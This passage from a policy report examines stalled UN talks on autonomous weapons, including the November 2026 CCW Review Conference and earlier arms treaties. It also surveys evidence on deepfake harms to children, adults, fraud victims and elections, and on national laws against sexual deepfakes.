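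The American position then hardened. In 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions on military AI in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One, on military AI and international security in general, passed by 166 votes to 5. The other, on AI in nuclear command systems, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Support was about 50 votes lower for the resolution on nuclear weapons, the weapons that the nuclear powers and their allies care about most.

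Voluntary declarations were supposed to be easier to agree on than a treaty. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes in its 2026 yearbook that governments have paid increasing attention since 2023 to military AI as a whole, not only to autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed, and the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These declarations have the advantage of covering AI targeting aids, which the CCW talks mostly leave out and which account for nearly all the documented harm to civilians.

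But voluntary texts have also lost support. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a statement of principles on human control, clear lines of command and risk assessment, BTW Media reported. China and the United States both declined, though the United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. He meant that restraint may help a less scrupulous rival, as in the two-state game.

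The dilemma explains why a state would not want to obey a limit alone, but it doesn't fully explain why a state would refuse to sign a text it could legally ignore. Governments may expect even voluntary principles to constrain them, because allies, judges and their own officers will cite those principles. If so, the declarations have more effect than critics suppose, which also makes it harder to get states to sign them.

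### The Review Conference of November 2026

Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol (a binding treaty attached to the CCW) by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a faster schedule of 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

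According to the legal news site Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty with immediate prohibitions, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over the right of observers, including the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups, to speak. Russia blocked the agenda over the issue, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected the objection and feared that it would take up a day or more of the five-day meeting, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

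Russia had used the tactic before. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so members held their whole annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 annual meeting had a shortened format without a general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. A working paper that the United Nations (2025) issued only in Russian, for a related CCW conference that November, gives an example of such restrictions. It would have allowed each non-state observer to speak once, informally, after states had finished discussing every substantive item.

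Once the talks began, the mandate shrank from one draft to the next. The table follows Løvold's (2026) account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", with all the alternatives in brackets |
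| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his details are hearsay, such as a report that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and everyone had settled on "elaborate". Reuters also saw a late draft that did not immediately provide for binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

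The change of verb probably matters less than the campaigners' reaction suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, at Russia's own suggestion, and five years later it had produced a binding treaty. The loss of the word "protocol" matters more, because the cybercrime negotiators knew they were writing a treaty, whereas the Group of Governmental Experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and only then recommend whether it should be binding.

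The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", but the members have since moved from "possible measures" to "an instrument". Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states could regulate. Switzerland called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, but an objection from any member in 2028 could still block anything the experts write before then.

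### What the counts of supporters measure

Advocates of a treaty cite several numbers to show that most of the world agrees with them. Each comes from a different question, so the numbers don't conflict.

| Number of states | Date | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | Voted in a General Assembly committee to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| 130 | November 2026 | Expressed support for a binding instrument, by the campaigners' worldwide count |
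| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a binding instrument, or were open to negotiating one, by the campaigners' count halfway through the Review Conference |
| More than 70, including 66 CCW members | August 2026 | Said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft |
| 42 | September 2025 | Made a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on that basis |

The figure of 163 is the largest partly because the resolution didn't specify a binding instrument, so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. Every UN member could also take part, including those outside the CCW. Five countries voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), and nine abstained.

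The figure of 98 comes closer to measuring support for a treaty, but it still combines supporters with governments that are only willing to talk. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, mentions only the supporters, while Jurist's description of the same count includes both groups. The coalition also has an interest in a high number. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the coalition's worldwide total of 130 alongside its director's estimate that only about a dozen states are opposed.

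The number of states ready to negotiate grew from 42 (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) to more than 70 within a year (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). If all 98 states in the November count belong to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members, more than the two-thirds that many international bodies require for important decisions. But counting governments gives Panama the same weight as the United States. The five states that voted no include owners of some of the world's most advanced drones and missiles, and two of the five are fighting or have recently fought large wars.

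### How consensus works and who benefits

In the CCW, consensus means that a decision passes if none of the 128 members formally objects. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Real objections aren't independent, and small countries seldom hold out alone, but the calculation shows why drafters keep deleting whatever any member dislikes.

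A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States could let others adopt one and stay out. It probably has three reasons to use its veto instead. Allies and journalists would judge all states by a protocol from the main UN forum on such weapons, including those that hadn't joined. Allies that joined might also refuse to buy American autonomous drones or to fight alongside them. And staying in the talks with a veto lets a state shape the text, which it couldn't do if it left.

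There is also a reasonable case for consensus, since rules that the weapons' owners accept may restrain more weapons than stricter rules they reject. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, within the consensus framework. The CCW was designed to work that way, and all five of its protocols were adopted by consensus, though the latest dates from 2003.

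A complete collapse in November might have been worse for opponents of a treaty than the vague mandate they got, because it would have given the majority a reason to leave. Fortune (2021) reported that some observers had already seen the failure of 2021 as the best opportunity in years to act effectively. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes states looking for alternatives in the General Assembly and regional forums. Supporters of a treaty were also reluctant to give up. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said on the last day.

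A majority of states can get around a veto if they want to. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

### Three earlier treaties

The protocol on blinding lasers is the CCW's best precedent. Members agreed on it at a review conference in Vienna in October 1995. The United States had resisted a ban, but the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently a few weeks before the deal, and the army cancelled a laser weapon it had been about to produce. The United States did not formally join the protocol until 2009, so for more than 13 years the world's strongest military power kept to a rule that did not bind it. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since 1995.

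This precedent is less impressive than it sounds, because the Pentagon changed its mind before the protocol existed. Pressure from the negotiations may well have contributed, but the army also gave up little. It shows that consensus can work when the major powers don't much want the weapon.

Talks on anti-personnel landmines did produce a treaty, but outside the CCW. After CCW members failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write one, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

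American conduct after that looks almost like compliance. US forces have used anti-personnel mines only once on record since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002. The country also exported none for three decades, but the treaty can't have caused that, because Congress had stopped the exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, where Russia has laid them in huge numbers since 2022. The treaty's clearest effect on governments that had not joined was that open trade in these mines almost ended, which made them harder to buy or sell.

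The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions followed a similar route. After CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, Norway started a separate process that produced a ban within two years, again without the United States, Russia or China. The ban seems to have had some influence on the United States even though it rejected the treaty. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using its least reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018, and in 2016 the last American manufacturer stopped making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. But the Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, and in 2023 it began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined, have both fired them throughout the war.

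A ban agreed without the major powers thus seems to affect their arms trade and their conduct in small wars much more than their conduct in a large war they fear losing. This is discouraging for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the armies most likely to have used them are Russia's and Ukraine's, and a treaty probably wouldn't change how they fight each other. It might still stop other governments from acquiring the weapons and manufacturers from selling them to militias, which would matter a lot if cheap drones that hunt people are about to spread.

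### Missing evidence or military interest?

The main opponents of a treaty are Russia, which says that existing law is sufficient, and the United States, which prefers voluntary norms. There is very little public evidence that autonomous weapons, strictly defined, have killed civilians, but neither country relies on this to justify its position. Both could keep their positions even if investigators confirmed many such deaths.

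The precedents also suggest that governments' willingness to give up a weapon depends more on its military usefulness than on evidence of harm. Governments banned blinding lasers before the lasers had blinded anyone in battle. Landmines were killing or maiming thousands of people every year by the mid-1990s, yet five of the largest military powers still refused to give them up.

Opponents of a treaty also have plans for these weapons. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, and a Pentagon memo of January 2026 set out how to speed up military AI. Some of this interest comes from fear of what rivals are building. Better ways of checking compliance could ease that fear, but they would not sway a government that expects to win the arms race.

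A lack of evidence of harm may explain why the majority has not yet left the talks. The landmine campaign had survivors, surgeons and maps of minefields, which helped to persuade medium-sized countries that a treaty without the great powers was worth pursuing. Campaigners against autonomous weapons can't yet name a victim. Many of the countries that would have to lead also have their own military reasons to hesitate. They are American allies, and some of those closest to Russia have been leaving the landmine treaty.

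The United States switched its vote from yes in 2023 to no in 2026, which shows that governments can change their minds about their interests. But switching back would not by itself produce a treaty. The Biden administration preferred voluntary rules to binding ones even though it voted for the first General Assembly resolution, and Russia would keep its veto in Geneva whoever was the American president.

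## How much harm do deepfakes do, and to whom?

Unlike autonomous weapons, deepfakes have a great many known victims. The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual images of children, followed by sexual images of adults and then fraud. It is weakest for elections and war, although politicians who call for international rules often mention falsehoods and lost trust first.

### What it takes to make a fake

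A single photograph is often enough to make a sexual deepfake of someone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, reports in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* that many websites can turn one picture of a child into a sexual video. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, cite an estimate that a one-minute pornographic deepfake takes one clear photograph, about 25 minutes of processing and no money. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a bot on the messaging service Telegram that made a sexual still image from a woman's photograph in five to seven seconds.

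Realistic video of a whole scene needs more computing power but is still cheap. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three freely available models to make 1,626 five-second clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience. This took about 440 hours on specialist chips, or 16 minutes per clip. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, each clip would have cost about 80 cents. Voices are no harder to fake. The magician who made the fake Biden recording for the New Hampshire calls in 2024 told reporters that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

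People are bad at spotting fakes, though not hopeless. Shykula and colleagues showed people muted clips, some real and some made by seven video generators. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195 people on real and fake videos. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong ran an online listening game with 1,768 players and fakes from 138 voice systems.

| Study | Material | Fakes that people called fake | Real items that people called fake |
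|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Muted five-second videos | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Videos | 72% | 21% |
| Müller and Choong | Recorded speech | 71.2% | 35.9% |

Someone guessing at random would call real and fake items "fake" equally often. In all three studies, people called fake items "fake" about twice as often as real ones, or more, so they were noticing some difference. The claim in the full title of *DF26* that "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore" therefore goes too far.

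But this ability isn't much use if most of what people see is real. Someone who watched 1,000 clips, 10 of them fake, and did as well as the people in the first row would catch about 5 fakes and mistake about 238 real clips for fakes. They also wouldn't know which judgments to trust, since the participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were equally confident about fake and real videos.

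Other research is more discouraging. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of fake faces and reports that untrained people often did little better than chance at spotting the best ones. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites an experiment on political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance, even with a warning or a reward for accuracy.

Software can do much better, but only on fakes similar to those it was trained on. Shykula and colleagues scored nine detectors by how often each would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an earlier collection of deepfakes, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips. All nine were trained on a dataset published in 2019. Retraining would probably help until the next generators came out. In the listening game, an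 in-house detector got 94.5% of judgments right. One of that study's two authors also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection.

Poor detection matters most for fraud and politics, where the liar needs the audience to believe the recording. A sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Sexual images of children

The IWF's analysts assessed 3,443 AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. AI made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos they dealt with that year. The most severe category under British law accounted for 65% of the AI videos and 43% of the others. The IWF also found 6,310 AI still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the still images for which analysts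 recorded age and gender.

These figures count what one organisation found. They don't measure how much material exists or how many children it depicts. The total can jump when analysts discover a single forum, which can hold thousands of images, or when more people send in reports. It also leaves out most of what offenders keep on their own computers or share in encrypted chats. Analysts may also fail to recognise some AI images as synthetic. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that they can often tell only because they already know the child in the image.

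The size of the increase also depends on which material is counted. Videos rose more than 260-fold in 2025, but the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives an increase of only 14% for AI images and videos together, to 8,029. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third in 2025 before surging in 2026. Offenders' interest in making them seems unlikely to have fallen and risen so quickly. The growth in videos is still convincing, because it is so large and because the tools for making realistic video improved greatly over the same period.

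Surveys of children are a better guide to how many become victims. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, worked with Interpol and the campaign group ECPAT to survey about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. Researchers combined the answers with population figures to estimate that someone had turned the images of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) says that this many children "disclosed" the abuse, although only about 11,000 took part in the survey. In the worst-affected countries the rate was about 1 in 25, or roughly 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Sampling error alone means the true rate there could be anywhere from about 3%, which is nearly one child in every class of 30, to about 5%.

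American figures vary much more. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the US child-safety organisation Thorn, found that 6% of teenagers reported being direct victims. But in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), 36.3% of the 557 teenagers surveyed reported that someone had made such an image of them without consent. Steel recruited from a commercial panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part. More than half of those who completed the survey also said they had used a "nudification" tool, which shows what someone might look like without clothes, on a picture of themselves. It would be very surprising if that were true of American teenagers in general. The 6% figure is much more believable, although it misses victims who never learn that an image exists or won't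 tell a survey company about it.

British children are also asking for help more often. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that the children believed were fake. It received 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

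Whether an image harms a particular child depends partly on what it shows. Many offenders use pictures of children they know, or make new scenes with a child whose abuse has already been filmed. These are deepfakes in the strict sense, and the child is a direct victim. Other images depict nobody real. UNICEF argues that they still feed demand and make it harder for police to find children who need rescuing, since an investigator can spend days searching for a child who doesn't exist. The IWF adds that AI material raises the risk that viewers will go on to abuse children in person. That is plausible but hard to establish, because people who seek out such material may already be more dangerous than others. The harm to real children is serious enough to justify rules without that claim.

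### Sexual deepfakes of adults

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), the largest survey of adults, covered 16,693 people in ten countries in mid-2023. It found that 8.0% reported that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way without their permission. Men reported this more often than women (9.4% compared with 6.6%).

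The question covered any alteration, including a crude joke made with ordinary software, and was asked before many of the easiest AI tools existed. In another study, Umbach and other colleagues asked specifically about deepfakes, and only 1.2% of respondents reported that someone had made one depicting them, again with a higher rate among men. Flynn and colleagues found rates from about 1.8% to 14.1% in studies of adults. These estimates are too far apart to show a trend, and researchers would need to repeat the same question over several years to find one.

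Nearly all accounts describe women as the main victims, and counts of the images themselves support this. Flynn and colleagues cite estimates that 96% to 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that about 99% of the people in them are women. These estimates predate the latest video generators, which people also use for jokes and advertisements, so the pornographic share may since have fallen. But women still predominate in newer data. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that about 81% of the people in sexual images made by X's chatbot Grok in early 2026 looked female.

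The surveys and the image counts can both be right, because a survey gives equal weight to a picture that one friend showed another and a video that thousands of strangers watched. Umbach and colleagues also asked about the effects of sexual image abuse of all kinds, from secret filming to threats. Men were more likely to say they were fine with what happened or found it funny. One Australian described the people involved as "army boys who were having a laugh". Women were about 1.7 times as likely to report damage to their mental health and twice as likely to report that the same person abused them in other ways. The evidence therefore supports the claim that sexual deepfakes harm women most, but not that hardly any men are victims. Male victims may also get less sympathy. Flynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged that the same abuse harmed men less than women.

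Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims, 11 of them women, and 10 people who had made, shared or threatened to share such images. Victims described anxiety, shame and trouble with work and family. Leaking a real intimate photograph commonly has these effects too, but fakes seemed worse or different in two ways. Victims had to persuade other people that the image was false, and a threat could work even if they had never taken an intimate photograph. One woman described "really bad anxiety" about the constant possibility that someone would share an image. We can't tell from 15 interviews how common these effects are, but the victims' accounts explain why labelling an image as fake doesn't undo the harm.

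In South Korea, more than 220,000 people had joined the Telegram room with the five-second bot. These were members, not victims, and some may only have watched. *My body is not your Porn* also describes students making sexual images of their teachers, and one student who made 177 deepfakes, some of children, and sold them in chat rooms. In the ten-country survey, South Korean women were 1.8 times as likely as South Korean men to report sexual image abuse of some kind, by far the widest gap in any country where women reported more than men.

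Nearly half the victims of image abuse in the ten-country survey said the offender was a current or former partner, and almost a third of all victims had told nobody about the abuse.

### Fraud

The best-documented large deepfake fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. Later that year, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that used deepfakes and took about $46 million from its victims.

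The FBI began publishing figures on AI-related fraud in its report for 2025. Americans filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. This is about $40,000 per complaint and 4% of all losses in the report. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported. Americans lost $8.6 billion to investment scams in total, so more than nine-tenths of that money was lost to scams with no confirmed use of AI.

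It isn't clear how much of the $893 million involved deepfakes. The FBI's category includes cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities or relatives, but also invented social media profiles and forged identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI thinks the total may be too low, since many people never report a scam and others don't realise that the voice on the phone was synthetic. But some victims may blame AI for what a skilled liar did without it. And even when criminals used a deepfake, an ordinary lie might have got the same money, since investment fraud was common long before deepfakes existed.

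Larger numbers usually come from companies with something to sell. Resemble AI put losses from deepfake fraud at more than $200 million worldwide in the first quarter of 2025. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the total Americans reported losing to online crime that year, most of which probably had nothing to do with AI, though people often quote the forecast as one for deepfakes. In a 2023 survey by McAfee, which sells security software, one in four people said an AI voice scam had happened to them (10%) or to someone they knew (15%). People who get a strange call also can't reliably tell whether AI made the voice.

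Fraud therefore supports premise 1, but less strongly than sexual abuse does. It has real victims and causes very large losses, and official figures show the rough scale. But the evidence doesn't include an estimate of how much criminals would have stolen without deepfakes.

### Elections and war

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI made them easy to produce and billions of people were about to vote. Researchers who later looked for the damage found much less than many had feared.

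*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines every case in a journalists' database of AI use in the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78 cases nobody was trying to deceive; some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, using an actor, an editing program or a misleading caption. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that any of them had meaningfully changed a result. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting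 a low number, but it also had more data than anyone else.

The most frequently cited case is from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both denied having the conversation, and fact-checkers found signs that AI had been used. Slovak media rules restrict campaign coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by 18.0% to 22.9%.

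To reverse the order of the two parties, the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters directly from one to the other, or keep about 5% at home. That isn't impossible, but nobody has measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it. Smer had also led most polls that year. Commentators who called the election the first swung by a deepfake mostly inferred this from the sequence of events.

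The New Hampshire calls are better documented but probably mattered less. State officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received one. Biden won the primary easily, even as a write-in candidate. Some people may have stayed home because of the call, which would be a real harm to them, but there is no sign that it affected the outcome.

Later fakes were more convincing, but none clearly changed the result of an election. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. In the Netherlands that month, Geert Wilders apologised after the press revealed that two of his party's members of parliament were behind a Facebook page that posted AI images of a rival, Frans Timmermans. Both men's parties lost seats. Before Hungary's election of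 April 2026, an aide to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán shared an AI video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar seemed to promise pension cuts. Magyar's party won. A realistic deepfake released late in a campaign doesn't guarantee a win, but these fakes may still have had some effect. Connolly, for example, might have won by more without one.

Experiments suggest that deepfake video adds little to what propagandists could already do. Soubhik Barari and colleagues showed Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text, and the video deceived about as many people as the audio or the text did. Most voters also have firm loyalties, and people who enjoy a fake about a politician may already dislike that politician.

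Fakes are also common in war, but their effects are no easier to find. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. It was clumsy, Zelensky denied it almost at once, and there is no record of soldiers obeying it. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. Many viewers may have been misled about who was winning, but view counts don't measure how many people believed the videos or acted on them.

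### Calling real recordings fake

Deepfakes could also do harm without fooling anyone, by giving guilty people an excuse. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". As the public learns that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on tape can more plausibly claim that the tape is fake.

Politicians have tried to dismiss unwelcome photographs and recordings as AI fakes. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit, although thousands of people had been there. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked recordings in which he seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged the second recording authentic but could not determine whether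 the first was. Despite his denial, he lost the finance ministry within weeks.

The best experimental evidence on whether politicians gain by falsely calling real scandals misinformation comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal through text or video, and then of the politician's response. A false claim of misinformation won back more support than silence or an apology when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly failed when it was shown on video. The false claims didn't reduce people's general trust in the media in either case.

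That result is reassuring, but it may be out of date. The experiments predate widely available realistic AI video, and video may have protected the truth only because people thought it was hard to fake. Müller and Choong found a hint that this kind of trust is weakening, at least for sound. Players of their listening game recognised 72.7% of real recordings as real in 2021, but only 64.1% in the new study. They spotted about as many fakes as before, so they seem to have become more suspicious of everything. But the real recordings came from different collections in the two studies, which could explain part of the drop. Suspicion is also sensible in a game where half the clips are fake, and the same people may be more trusting when they listen to the news.

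Outside politics, some offenders claim that genuine evidence of child abuse is AI-made and shows no real child, according to the IWF, which gives no number of cases. If the excuse works even occasionally, an abuser goes free, which is worse than a politician surviving a scandal.

### Harm to individuals and harm to democracy

Premise 1 holds for sexual deepfakes and reasonably well for fraud. Most of the proven harm is to individuals, and women and girls suffer the worst of it. For elections, the premise is currently supported only by a few alarming incidents and a plausible mechanism.

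An advocate could still defend election rules as a precaution, as the ICRC does for autonomous weapons, because the evidence doesn't rule out small effects. A typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would miss a deepfake that moved 1% of voters, enough to decide a close race. Fakes are also getting better and cheaper. But precaution is harder to defend here than for weapons, because censors could misuse rules about political falsehood. Advocates of international rules on deepfakes should start with a ban on sexual images made without consent, because the evidence of harm is strongest for those images and the ban would be much less open to such misuse.

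The personal harm deepfakes do can also be political. In 2018 a pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, a prominent critic of the government, spread across the country. Strangers published her phone number and sent her threats, and she later wrote that she had become more cautious about what she posted online. A study of vote shares would not detect this kind of harm, and nobody knows how many women have left public life, or decided not to enter it, because of similar abuse.

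## Is national law enough against deepfakes?

National law works much better against local offenders than against websites abroad. A UN treaty might help with those sites, but it is not yet in force and probably doesn't cover sexual deepfakes of adults.

### Making, sharing, supplying and labelling

Governments have intervened at four different steps.

| Step | Main examples | What the law does | What it tends to miss |
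|---|---|---|---|
| Making | South Korea, England and Wales | Punishes people who make sexual deepfakes without consent | Makers whom police can't identify or reach |
| Sharing | United States | Punishes publication and makes platforms remove images within 48 hours of a valid request | Copies the victim hasn't found, and sites that ignore requests |
| Supplying the tool | European Union | Bans AI systems that make such images, unless they have adequate safeguards | Anonymous suppliers abroad, and people running free models at home |
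| Labelling | European Union, China | Makes companies mark AI output | Images that do harm even with a label |

South Korea's law is among the strictest. Making a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and keeping or watching one carries up to three, according to Bailie's *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In England and Wales it is an offence to make or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if nobody shares it. Such laws let police act before an image spreads, but police seldom learn of an image that stays on its maker's phone. South Korean police caught 682 suspects in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers, though skilled adults may have been harder to catch.

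In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has adopted a 48-hour rule too, and in September its regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images. Fast removal means fewer people see an image, but the victim usually has to find it first and then ask each site separately to take it down.

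Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general chatbots as well as dedicated "nudifiers", but exempts systems with adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). National regulators will have to decide how easily users can bypass a safeguard before it stops counting as adequate. Users can get round the filters OpenAI and Google already have (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026).

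The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. The fine is a much greater threat to large companies than to the small sites that specialise in this abuse.

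The EU and China also require labels. AI companies in the EU must mark synthetic output in a form that software can read, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The grace period for older systems ended the day the nudifier ban began. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. Labels might warn a voter or a bank clerk that content is fake, but they do little for a woman shown in a fake sexual image.

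National law sometimes fails for domestic reasons that a treaty would not fix, such as a shortage of trained prosecutors. Mexico has had a law against sharing intimate images without consent for years, but only 0.5% of complaints about such images reach court, according to IVADO's *AI-Facilitated Non-Consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

### What an audit of the European Parliament found

The most detailed recent evidence on how EU law deals with abusive websites comes from Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, two months before the nudifier ban took effect, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or covert photographs of women. The searches linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six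 female members, compared with about one in 110 male members.

A member could fall into several of the audit's categories.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image, still online | 8 |
| A page that put the member's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| A working page or forum request under the member's name | 11 |
| A search result that no longer led to any findable content | 37 |
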